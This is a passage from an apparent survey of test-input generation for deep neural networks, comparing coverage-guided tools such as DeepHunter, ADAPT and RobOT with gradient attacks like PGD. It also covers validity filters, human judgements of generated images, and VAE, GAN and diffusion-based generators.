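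The rule for picking seeds also made a large difference. With neuron coverage as the guide, DeepHunter found 2,096 failures when it favoured rarely picked seeds, but only 680 when it used TensorFuzz's rule, which favours the newest seeds. The unguided search found 390 failures.

### ADAPT and its choice of neurons

ADAPT uses gradients, like DeepXplore, but learns during the search which neurons to activate. Lee, Cha and colleagues developed it because they found that fixed rules for choosing neurons worked well on some networks and badly on others (*Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, 2020).

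ADAPT takes a network, a seed image and a coverage criterion. It describes every neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether the neuron is in the last quarter of the layers and whether it has never been active. A strategy is a list of 29 weights between −1 and 1, and a neuron's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has. If a strategy gives 0.7 to being in the last quarter, −0.2 to never having been active and 0 to everything else, a neuron with both features scores 0.5. ADAPT picks the ten neurons with the highest scores and changes the image in three small steps that raise their combined output. It keeps the new image for further changes if that image covers something new and is still close to the seed.

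ADAPT begins its search with 100 random strategies. After trying them all, it selects the ones that covered the most, alone or together, mixes pairs of them, adds a little random noise, and tries the 100 new strategies that result. The search stops at a time limit, which Lee and colleagues set at ten minutes per seed for small networks and an hour for large ones.

On VGG-19, ADAPT reached 67.8% neuron coverage, compared with 49.5% for the next best method. It also found many more failures. The table shows results with neuron coverage as the criterion, from 20 seeds on LeNet-5 and 10 on VGG-19. DLFuzz is another gradient-based generator, and "wrong labels" counts distinct pairs of a seed and an incorrect answer.

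| Neurons that the tool tries to activate | LeNet-5, failures per seed | LeNet-5, wrong labels | VGG-19, failures per seed | VGG-19, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned during the search (ADAPT) | 3,975 | 109 | 5,301 | 265 |
| Random | 225 | 39 | 1,135 | 56 |
| Never active so far (DeepXplore's rule) | 39 | 37 | 695 | 25 |
| Most often active (DLFuzz) | 2 | 4 | 4,713 | 9 |
| Three rules in turn (DLFuzz) | 184 | 45 | 2,131 | 100 |

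TensorFuzz found no failures in any of the experiments. DLFuzz found 4,713 failures per seed on VGG-19, but they involved only nine different wrong labels, so most were near-repeats.

The results are less favourable to coverage than they look. Targeting neurons that have never been active is the most direct way to raise neuron coverage, but on all four networks it found fewer failures than choosing neurons at random. On VGG-19, ADAPT learned to give the feature that marks never-active neurons one of the three lowest weights. Another of the 29 features records whether a neuron was active when the network failed, and on both LeNet networks it had one of the three highest weights. ADAPT therefore uses information about failures as well as coverage, which may explain part of its success. Lee and colleagues did not compare ADAPT with PGD.

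A tester may want to raise several criteria at once. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) treats them as separate objectives instead of combining them into one score. Searches of this kind keep a population of altered inputs, favour those that no other input beats on every objective, and alter these again, usually for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose image A covers 5 new neurons and 40 new sections, image B covers 8 and 10, and image C covers 4 and 30. A and B survive, but C does not, because A is better on both. The paper reports higher coverage on VGG-16 and the LeNet networks, and some of the new inputs were adversarial. However, because the search optimises coverage, the increase is weak evidence that the method is better at finding failures.

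### Adding a coverage goal to an attack

DeepXplore, DeepHunter and ADAPT differ from an ordinary attack in many ways, so a direct comparison can't isolate the effect of coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, instead took two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and added a term that tends to raise neuron coverage. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the quantity to minimise becomes

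$$\alpha L(x+\delta,y)+\|\delta\|_\infty+\lambda\sum_l D\big(\text{out}_l(x+\delta),U\big)$$

The first term is small when the network misclassifies the altered image $x+\delta$, and the second is the largest change to any pixel. The new third term measures how unevenly activity is spread over the neurons of each layer $l$. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the layer's distribution of activity and $U$, a perfectly even distribution. For a layer of four neurons, the divergence is 0.45 if one neuron has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, and 0 if each has 25%. Spreading activity more evenly tends to push quiet neurons over the threshold.

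Harel-Canada and colleagues tested four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two steering networks. They varied the attack, its settings, the layer to which the term applied and the weight $\lambda$, and each combination produced a suite of 100 altered images. There were 2,095 suites in all. As the weight increased, the average success rate of the attacks fell:

| Weight of the coverage term | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
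|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

This shows that the added term does not help these attacks find failures. It is weaker evidence that coverage itself does harm, because an equally weighted term unrelated to coverage might have lowered the success rate just as much by diverting effort from the first goal. The term also raised coverage only on average. On one of the steering networks, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 16% lower than for the original images.

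The main analysis correlated the suites' coverage with three properties that a tester might want. It produced 64 results for each property, and Harel-Canada and colleagues counted correlations of 0.7 or higher as strong.

| Property of the suite | Strong positive link with coverage | Negative link with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that cause failures | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
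| Balance of the network's answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong positive correlations between coverage and failures came from the same digit classifier under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Of the other results for failures, 21 were positive and 8 undefined. Most of the correlations, positive or negative, were weak, and many were not statistically significant. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage is likely to harm the search for failures, but their figures are more consistent with coverage and failures being nearly unrelated.

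The evidence on naturalness is stronger. Harel-Canada and colleagues used two automatic measures from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high if a separate classifier clearly recognises something in each image and the images show a variety of things. The Fréchet Inception Distance is low if the altered images resemble the originals in the features such a classifier extracts. In one pair of suites, coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.33 while the Inception Score fell from 1.97 to 1.48 and the distance rose from 0.10 to 2.96. The link between higher coverage and lower naturalness was clearer for the Carlini-Wagner attack than for PGD, probably because PGD's fixed limit on changes to an image leaves little room for naturalness to vary.

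To measure balance, Harel-Canada and colleagues borrowed a formula from ecology, Pielou's evenness:

$$E=-\frac{\sum_{k} p_k\log p_k}{\log |C|}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of images that the network puts in class $k$, and $|C|$ is the number of classes. Evenness is 1 if the network predicts each digit equally often and 0 if it always predicts the same one. If half the predictions are 8 and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine digits, evenness is 0.78. Most of the correlations between coverage and evenness were positive, though usually not strong, so they don't support the claim that higher coverage generally biases the predictions.

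A separate experiment does show how bias can arise. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, while images of a 6 activate few. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit to raise coverage. Coverage increased by about 40%, and the network classified 45% of the altered images as 8s, because making an image look a little like an 8 was an easy way to activate more neurons.

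Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined suites from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, which generates driving images. Coverage had no strong positive link with any of the three properties in DeepXplore's suites, and had one only with balance in DeepTest's. Many of the driving images had turned completely white, so no steering angle could be correct.

### DeepHunter against PGD

In their study of coverage and model quality, Yan and colleagues compared DeepHunter with PGD on eight networks. Each method generated 1,000 images per network. SADL-1, SADL-2 and SADL-3 are classifiers for SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers.

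| Network | Misclassified, DeepHunter | Misclassified, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 92.5% | 100% |
| LeNet-4 | 90.0% | 100% |
| LeNet-5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| SADL-1 | 61.7% | 100% |
| SADL-2 | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| SADL-3 | 64.4% | 100% |

PGD did better than DeepHunter on seven of the eight networks, and much better on SADL-1 and SADL-3. This is expected because PGD follows the gradient of the loss, while DeepHunter alters images without using the gradient and then checks the result. A tester who only wants many failures should therefore use PGD. The comparison cannot show whether coverage improves DeepHunter, because that would require comparing it with DeepHunter without coverage.

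Yan and colleagues also found that PGD made much smaller changes, at most 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, compared with an average of 0.96 to 0.99 for DeepHunter. This measure, the largest change to any single pixel, is unfair to shifts and rotations. Consider a row of six pixels through a white stroke on a black background:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
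| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pixel 3 has gone from white to black and pixel 5 from black to white, so the measured change is 1, the largest possible, though a person would hardly notice that the digit had moved. PGD could alter all 784 pixels by 0.3, covering the picture in visible noise, and the measured change would be only 0.3. Rotation also produces a large measured change wherever a sharp edge moves. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they used the measure because both tools use it to decide whether an image is acceptable.

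The CIFAR-10 figures are even harder to interpret. DeepHunter's average change was more than 3, which is impossible if brightness runs from 0 to 1, while PGD's was 0.031. The two figures may be on different scales, so the claim that PGD's changes were up to 100 times smaller is unreliable.

Yan and colleagues modified gradient attacks to look for failures while limiting the change in coverage. The attacks still succeeded almost every time on all the networks, so inputs can make a network fail without adding much coverage. DeepHunter doesn't lose such failures, because it saves every failure before it checks coverage.

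Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with more networks. They added a fourth collection, the EuroSAT satellite images, and the one-step gradient attack. The gradient attacks again caused more misclassifications than the coverage-guided methods, and the difference was statistically significant ($p<0.001$).

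Yang and colleagues suspected that rotating, shifting and blurring images might be limiting DeepHunter's performance. They built one version that could only rotate, shift, blur, scale and shear images, and another that could only change pixel values through contrast, brightness and noise. The number of failures the two versions caused did not differ significantly ($p=0.45$), so the type of alteration probably doesn't explain PGD's advantage.

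### Retraining on generated inputs

Finding fewer failures would matter less if those failures were more useful for retraining, where developers add the failing inputs, correctly labeled, to the training data. Pei and colleagues reported that retraining on images generated by DeepXplore improved accuracy by up to 3%.

Yan and colleagues retrained networks either on images from coverage-guided testing or with adversarial training, which generates new PGD images throughout training. They then tested each network on ordinary images, DeepHunter's images and PGD images. The table gives accuracy for three of the eight networks, with the change from the original network in percentage points:

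| Network and type of retraining | Ordinary images | DeepHunter images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, coverage-guided | 98.7% (+0.1) | 90.3% (+2.4) | 0% (0) |
| LeNet-1, PGD | 97.6% (−1.1) | 91.3% (+3.4) | 19.2% (+19.2) |
| ResNet-20, coverage-guided | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| ResNet-20, PGD | 86.7% (−5.0) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% (+36.6) |
| SADL-1, coverage-guided | 94.0% (+4.3) | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% (0) |
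| SADL-1, PGD | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% (+46.6) |

Each kind of retraining mainly protected a network against its own kind of image. Retraining on coverage-guided images left accuracy under PGD at or near zero on most networks. PGD training greatly improved accuracy under PGD, but it lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images for five of the eight networks and raised it only slightly for the three digit classifiers. Learning to recognise a rotated house number evidently doesn't teach a network to ignore small, carefully chosen pixel changes, or vice versa.

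The gains on DeepHunter's images were small, but the original LeNet-1 already classified about 88% of the images in this test correctly, which left less room for improvement. DeepHunter had fooled LeNet-1 92.5% of the time in the earlier comparison, so the retraining test must have used an easier set. Retraining also failed completely in one case, where VGG-16 classified only 10% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly after training on coverage-guided images, no better than guessing among ten classes.

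Yang and colleagues confirmed that training with gradient attacks tends to lower accuracy on coverage-guided tests ($p=0.024$). Accuracy still tended to drop when DeepHunter could only change pixel values, as the attacks do. The two approaches therefore seem to find different weaknesses, and not just because DeepHunter can also rotate images while the attacks only add noise. This is probably the best argument for using a tool like DeepHunter alongside PGD, even though DeepHunter finds fewer failures.

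Finding weaknesses with coverage-guided alterations does not necessarily show that coverage helps, because random alterations might find the same weaknesses. Yang and colleagues tested the role of coverage more directly. They altered part of the training data, selected images that the current network misclassified, retrained the network with them, and repeated this with the next part. In one version they selected only misclassified images that raised coverage, and in the other only those that did not. If coverage identifies more useful failures, the first version should produce better networks.

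Yang and colleagues compared the retrained networks on eleven measures, including accuracy under attack, confidence in errors, and the size of the change needed to fool them. None of the differences was statistically significant (*p*-values from 0.079 to 0.487), though a small benefit from raising coverage could have gone undetected. The comparison is still a well-designed test of whether coverage adds anything to retraining, because both groups of images consist entirely of failures and differ in whether they raise coverage.

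### Replacing coverage as the guide

In response to these results, two later generators, RobOT and SUNTest, give up coverage as the goal of the search. Jingyi Wang, Chen and colleagues argue in *RobOT* that a test is valuable if retraining on it makes the network more robust. (Zhiyu Wang, whose ranking study favoured surprise coverage, leads a different group.) RobOT takes a trained network, its training data and a target for accuracy under attack. It generates tests, retrains the network on them and the training data, and measures accuracy on a separate set of attacked images. It repeats this until the network meets the target or the testing budget runs out, then returns the improved network.

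The search is guided by the loss, as in PGD. RobOT's main score estimates how much further the loss could rise within the perturbation limit:

$$c(x^t)=\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \langle x-x^t,\nabla_x L(x^t)\rangle$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of images within the limit around the seed, and the angle brackets denote the sum of each pixel's possible change times its gradient. For a single pixel with a brightness of 0.40 in the seed and a limit of 0.25, the maximum brightness is 0.65. If the pixel is at 0.50 in the altered image and the gradient is 2, the score is $0.15\times2=0.30$. At 0.65 the pixel can't go any higher, so the score is 0. A low score therefore means the image is close to the worst case.

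Many coverage tools measure distance over all pixels together. For such distances, Wang and colleagues simplify the score to $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L(x^t)\|_2$, the limit multiplied by the overall size of the gradient. This formula ignores how far the image has already moved. In the example it gives 0.5 at both 0.50 and 0.65, so it measures how steep the loss is rather than how much room is left to increase it. It may still be a useful guide, but the reasoning behind the original score does not apply to it. RobOT's search keeps images whose score rises or is close to zero, so that the retraining data include both weaker and stronger attacks.

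Wang and colleagues compared RobOT's generator with ADAPT on four image collections, giving both the same time. After 20 minutes, ADAPT had produced an average of 17,864 failing images and RobOT 13,667, but retraining on RobOT's images led to higher average robustness, 51.1% compared with 34.2% for ADAPT's. The gap was largest on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, at 69.0% compared with 27.2%.

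The comparison favours RobOT, because Wang and colleagues measured robustness with PGD and the one-step gradient attack. RobOT's images come from a search that follows the loss, so they resemble the images from these attacks more than ADAPT's do, and retraining mainly protects a network against the kind of image it was retrained on. When Wang and colleagues retrained networks on images from gradient attacks, accuracy was on average 19 to 26 percentage points lower on images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT than on attacked images, depending on the tool. RobOT is a convincing improvement on ADAPT for defending against gradient attacks, but this doesn't make it a better general test of a network.

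Guo, Tao and colleagues published SUNTest in 2025 in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models*. It also focuses on neurons, but looks for those involved in errors. They criticize ADAPT and DLFuzz for choosing neurons without considering which ones are involved in wrong decisions, and gradient methods for often producing many similar failures.

SUNTest first runs the training data through the network and counts how often each neuron in a late layer is active on correctly classified and misclassified images. Each neuron has its own threshold for counting as active, based on its most common outputs. A formula from ordinary debugging then turns the counts into a suspicion score. Tarantula, one of the three formulas that Guo and colleagues tried, divides the share of misclassified images on which a neuron is active by the sum of that share and the same share for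 correctly classified images. A neuron active on 60% of the misclassified images and 10% of the correctly classified ones scores $0.6/(0.6+0.1)=0.86$, while a neuron active on equal shares of both scores 0.5.

The generator then works much like DeepHunter. It alters seed images with ten operations, including noise, blurring, shifts and rotation, saves those that change the network's answer, and repeats this a set number of times for each seed. An altered image that does not cause a failure replaces the current one if it has a higher score. The score is the sum of the outputs of randomly selected suspicious neurons plus, after the first failure, the distance to the nearest earlier failure. SUNTest also makes more use of operations that have recently raised the score or produced new types of failure.

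Guo and colleagues report that, on eight networks, their generator found up to 310.5 more failures than other generators and between 29.2 and 80.9 more types of failure. The average accuracy gain from retraining was up to 8.04% higher. Looking for different types of failure is an advance over counting failing images, but the distance in the score measures variety poorly. As printed, the formula adds up the outputs of all neurons in the layer before comparing two images, so activation traces of (1, 0) and (0, 1) count as identical.

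A high suspicion score also doesn't prove that a neuron causes errors. A neuron that responds to untidy handwriting would be active on many misread digits even if it helped the network read such handwriting. Guo and colleagues therefore reversed the signs of the suspicious neurons' weights and checked whether the network then made fewer mistakes, which is a more direct test of cause than coverage tools usually offer. The most informative baseline for showing that suspicious neurons improve the search would be the same generator with randomly chosen neurons, since random choice already beat DeepXplore's rule in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

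## Covering the space of valid inputs

Many generators record a failure whenever an altered image changes the network's answer. Such a failure may be useless because the image is no longer a valid input, like a digit that DeepXplore has brightened until the picture is almost white. The alteration may also turn one digit into another. If a 5 becomes a 1 and the network answers 1, the generator records a failure even though the network is right.

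Ordinary programs can check for bad input, as when a square-root function rejects a negative number, but an animal classifier given a picture of a car returns the name of an animal. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input does not have to be realistic, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog can still plainly show a dog. A failure counts only if the image is valid and keeps the label of the seed image it was made from.

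### A generative model as a filter

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked generated tests with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has two networks trained together, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. A VAE trained on digits usually rebuilds digits well and other pictures badly, so the quality of the rebuilt image indicates whether the original resembles the training data. Dola and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated MNIST digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, and for house numbers they used CIFAR-10 photographs as the contrast.

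They applied this filter to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that works out inputs to meet one coverage requirement at a time. Across eight classifiers of digits and house numbers, the filter rejected 42% of the tests on average, and it rejected every test from DeepConcolic.

These rejected tests still scored well on neuron criteria. On LeNet-1, 100 valid inputs from DeepXplore reached 69.2% neuron coverage and 100 invalid ones reached 67.3%. Together they reached 80.8%, so a tester guided by coverage would have kept the invalid images. In ordinary software, invalid inputs mostly exercise the error-handling code, but in a network they pass through the same neurons as valid ones.

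Dola and colleagues report that invalid inputs matched or exceeded the coverage of valid ones in 72% of comparisons using neuron coverage, KMNC, NBC and SNAC. This figure is somewhat inflated because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid inputs to compare. Invalid inputs did at least as well in 38 of the other 64 comparisons. The numbers of valid and invalid inputs also differed, but there is little sign that any of the four criteria can distinguish valid inputs from invalid ones.

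Dola and colleagues then built the filter into DeepXplore's search. The new objective is

$$\text{obj}(x)=\text{obj}_1(x)+\lambda\,p(x)$$

where $\text{obj}_1$ is DeepXplore's original objective, $p(x)$ is the probability that the VAE gives to rebuilding the image $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The tool keeps a failing image only if $p(x)$ is above the pass mark. From 200 seeds per network, it found 5.6 times as many valid failures on digits as the original DeepXplore, and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. However, the same VAE guided the search and judged the results. The experiment shows that a search can satisfy the filter, but not that people would agree with it.

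### Human judgements of generated images

Riccio and Tonella put this question to 220 people. They ran five generators on classifiers of MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and ImageNet photographs, and kept only images that the classifier appeared to misclassify. Two people labelled each image or marked it as not belonging to the task, and Riccio and Tonella dropped any image whose validity the two disagreed on. They also ran Dola and colleagues' filter on the same images.

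Among the generators, SINVAD changes the latent vector of a generative model, Feature Perturbations changes the outputs of a generative model's early layers, and DeepJanus converts a digit into curves and moves their control points. The table gives percentages, and "label kept" is a percentage of the images that people found valid.

| Generator | MNIST: valid, filter | MNIST: valid, people | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid, filter | SVHN: valid, people | SVHN: label kept |
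|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 35 | 81 | 92 | 51 | 77 | 79 |
| DLFuzz | 37 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 50 |
| SINVAD | 97 | 100 | 58 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| Feature Perturbations | 90 | 99 | 54 | 99 | 81 | 46 |
| DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 93 | 0 | 61 | 9 |

People recognised most of the images, but many no longer showed the original digit. SINVAD's house-number images were 90% valid, but only 9% of those kept their label, so about 8% of the recorded failures were genuine. A filter that checks whether an image resembles the training data cannot catch these images, because a 5 that has become a clear 1 still resembles the training data.

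The filter was also unreliable at judging validity. Riccio and Tonella report 78% agreement between automated filters and people overall, but the rate varied widely. On DeepXplore's digits, the filter rejected 65 of the 75 images that people found valid and accepted all 18 that people found invalid. A second filter, SelfOracle, did almost as badly on these images. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so a little grey noise makes an image unlike the training data without making it harder to read. Many of the tests behind the 42% figure may therefore have been legible.

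On ImageNet, both filters accepted every image, including four SINVAD images that both people had judged to show no real object. The two people agreed on ten SINVAD images in all. Riccio and Tonella suggest that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns to rebuild almost any texture, even when the whole picture is meaningless. The ImageNet sample had only 20 images per generator.

### Coverage measured on inputs

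Testers can also use an encoder to measure how varied a test suite is. The encoder turns each input into a few latent features, and the tester divides each feature's range into bins. The suite's score is the share of possible bin combinations that its inputs cover.

Suppose there are three features with four bins each. For digits, the features might correspond roughly to slant, thickness and width. Each of the three pairs of features has $4\times4=16$ combinations of bins, which makes 48 in total. Every image covers one combination for each pair, so an image in bin 2 for slant, bin 3 for thickness and bin 1 for width covers 3 of the 48. Full coverage therefore needs at least $48/3=16$ tests.

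Sixteen tests are enough if suitable images exist. If each feature's bins are numbered 0 to 3, the tests can use all 16 combinations of slant and thickness, with the width bin set to the remainder when the sum of the other two is divided by 4. Every pair of bins from two different features then occurs exactly once. Covering all combinations of the three features would take 64 tests. In general, $d$ features with $k$ bins each have $\binom{d}{t}k^t$ combinations of bins from $t$ features, and each input covers $\binom{d}{t}$ of them.

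Unlike NLC, this kind of score has all three properties that a coverage measure should have.

Dola's group used the idea in a method called input distribution coverage. According to *TEASMA* (2023), the method trains a VAE so that each latent feature corresponds to a separate feature of the inputs, then scores a test suite by the combinations of latent features it covers. Inputs that the VAE identifies as unlike its training data don't count towards the score.

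Manifold combination coverage takes all the features together instead of in small groups. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

$$MCC(T)=\frac{|\{\rho(q(x)) \mid x\in T\}|}{k^d}$$

where $q$ is the encoder and $\rho$ assigns each feature to one of $k$ bins. The bins are of unequal width so that each contains the same share of the training data. Byun and colleagues used seven features. Five bins per feature give $5^7=78{,}125$ combinations, so 10,000 tests can reach at most 12.8% coverage. Pairwise coverage of the same features would have only 525 combinations.

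Testers can use the decoder to see what a suite is missing. Byun and colleagues left the digits 2 and 6 out of a small test suite, decoded some of the uncovered combinations into images, and saw 2s and 6s. With neuron coverage, testers can't tell from an uncovered neuron which images to collect.

Because input coverage is measured on the inputs, the score does not depend on the network under test. Byun and colleagues consider this an advantage, because developers retrain networks constantly and would otherwise have to measure coverage again each time. But it also means that input coverage, like code coverage, cannot distinguish a good network from a bad one. It can show which kinds of input a test suite leaves out, but not where a particular network is likely to fail.

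### How well manifold coverage selects tests

Byun and colleagues judged test suites by three measures:

- Failure-revealing effectiveness is the share of tests on which the network fails.
- Semantic balance is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the suite's distribution of labels and that of the training data. It is 1 when the two are identical.
- Retraining efficacy is the network's performance after training on the suite as well as the original data.

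They tested nine networks, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and steering a car. For each criterion, they went through a large pool of test images in random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up to a fixed number of images.

On the digit classifiers, 7–8% of the tests chosen by manifold coverage revealed failures, compared with 11–12% of randomly chosen ones. On the steering networks, the shares were 31–65% for manifold coverage and 16–17% for random selection. The steering pool came from different driving conditions than the training data, which probably favours any criterion that selects novel inputs. Ranking tests by uncertainty mattered more than the choice of criterion. On the digit classifiers, it raised the share of tests that revealed failures to 31–41%, but adding manifold coverage lowered this to 20–29%.

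The case for manifold coverage is stronger when test suites are judged by their balance. On the steering networks, it raised the balance score from 0.64 with random selection to between 0.76 and 0.81. On the classifiers, random suites were already almost perfectly balanced because the pool contained equal numbers of each class. Ranking by uncertainty tends to upset this balance, and manifold coverage with five bins partly restored it on seven of the nine networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, balance rose from 0.78 to 0.85 while the share of failures fell from 37% to 30%.

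This supports using uncertainty to find failures and coverage to add variety. But balance was measured here only over labels, so for a classifier the obvious baseline would be to take equal numbers of images from each predicted class, which needs no VAE. In retraining, the criteria differed very little on the classifiers, and manifold coverage did slightly worse on average than neuron-based criteria.

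### Generating tests from latent vectors

CIT4DNN, also from Dola's group, generates tests from combinations of latent features. It chooses latent vectors that together cover the required combinations, including rare ones, and decodes them into images. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that a network does not necessarily get rare inputs wrong.

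The newest comparison points the same way. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, introduce LATTE, which moves a seed's latent vector three tenths of the way towards that of an image from another class. LATTE then replaces the result with the closest entries in a learned list of codes and decodes it. Duan and colleagues had each generator make 10,000 images and counted those on which two networks disagreed:

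| Images | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

Dwyer also worked on CIT4DNN, so the older tool is less likely to have been set up carelessly here than in most such comparisons. But nobody checked the labels, and an image partway between a 5 and a 1 may be ambiguous. If it is, the networks can disagree about it without either being at fault. CIT4DNN does not target such images, so it may do worse in this comparison partly because more of its images have a clear label.

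In a separate test with a single network, Duan and colleagues used another vision network, DINOv2, to measure how far images had moved from their seeds. LATTE's images stayed closer than those of SINVAD and a third tool, Mimicry. This suggests that LATTE better preserves general appearance, but an image can look much like its seed and still belong to a different class, as when a single added stroke turns a 1 into a 7. Encoding and decoding each seed without moving it would also help, by showing whether poor reconstruction alone changes the tested network's answer.

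### GANs and diffusion models

Other generators can produce sharper images than a VAE. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to make images from random vectors and another to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it in steps, often guided by a text prompt.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared all three with the same search. The search keeps 25 latent vectors, decodes them into images, and scores each image by the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. A negative score means the image was misclassified. Until that happens, the search recombines the ten best vectors, adds random noise and tries again, for up to 250 rounds, keeping every value within the range seen in training. Two of the study's 364 participants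 then judged each misclassified image.

The table shows results from 100 seeds per model, using the larger of two step sizes. Each cell gives the number of recorded failures, followed by the number that people confirmed as valid with the original label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 36 | 96 → 42 | 87 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 8 | 83 → 15 | 95 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 4 | 69 → 5 | 87 → 37 |
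| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 9 | 85 → 23 | 87 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 15 | 99 → 44 | 73 → 63 |

Ranking the tools by recorded failures would put the diffusion model first on house numbers, even though it had the fewest confirmed failures. With the smaller step size, it had 66 recorded failures, of which 15 were confirmed. The larger step size therefore made the tool look better but produced fewer useful tests.

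Diffusion was clearly best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Part of its advantage may come from prior training, because Maryam and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, a large model already trained on a vast collection of pictures, but trained the CIFAR-10 GAN from scratch. For ImageNet, they also adapted the diffusion model separately to teddy bears and to pizzas, which should help its images keep the intended label.

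Diffusion models are also slow. On CIFAR-10, generating one image took 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.7 milliseconds for the GAN. At 25 images per round, finding a recorded failure took about 11 minutes of computing with diffusion and about one second with the GAN. The GAN also needed far less computing per confirmed failure. But a tester would have to look at about 14 GAN images to find one genuine failure, compared with two or three from the diffusion model, so which model is cheaper to use depends on the price of human labelling.

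More recent work mostly tries to control the search better. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, which keeps a GAN's latent vectors close to the average, where images tend to be more typical. One strategy mixed the latent codes of two images and searched for the point where the classifier's answer changed. It found more failures than random truncation, and its tests were more valid and diverse. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) adapts a diffusion model to each image, so testers can control what the model changes without a specially prepared dataset. It reports that the resulting tests are realistic and reveal more informative failures than those from earlier generators.

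Not all recent comparisons measure validity directly. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compared DeepHunter, SINVAD and two other tools by their success at finding failures, the size of the change to each image and an automatic measure of visual similarity. None of these measures establishes that an image's original label is still correct.

### Blind spots and rejected inputs

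Generative models can be badly wrong about which inputs are unusual. Dola and colleagues note that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. They chose MNIST and SVHN for their study partly because models trained on these datasets do not have this problem, so their results may not carry over to other images.

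Whether an input counts as valid also depends on the model used to judge it. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, it rejected all of DLFuzz's digits. The VAE had rejected 36–46% of them for three of the classifiers and less than 1% for the fourth. Both models separated ordinary digits from clothing almost perfectly, but that task is easy, so success on it is weak evidence that a model judges borderline images correctly.

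A learned latent feature may not correspond to slant or thickness, and it may mix several properties that a person would keep apart. Decoding an uncovered combination of features helps, but the result may be a blur because no real digit has those features together. Full coverage may then be impossible, as with some of the neuron criteria. The score also depends on how many features and bins the tester chooses.

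A filter can also reject rare but real inputs. Dola and colleagues' VAE wrongly rejected 0.3% of MNIST test images and 2.4% of the house numbers. For MNIST that is about 30 of 10,000 images, but LeNet-5 fails on only about 100 of them, and untidy handwriting may well be common in both groups. The risk is greater for unfamiliar styles. DeepJanus generated black-and-white house numbers, and the filter rejected all 46 that people agreed were valid.

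Dola and colleagues suggest building the filter into the finished system, so that the system returns an error instead of a prediction when an input looks unfamiliar. Testers would then test the network on the inputs that the filter accepts, and test the filter on a wider range. If the filter rejected a snow-covered road sign that a driver could still read, testers would count this as a system failure instead of dropping the image from the test suite.

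## Judging a suite by the faults it exposes

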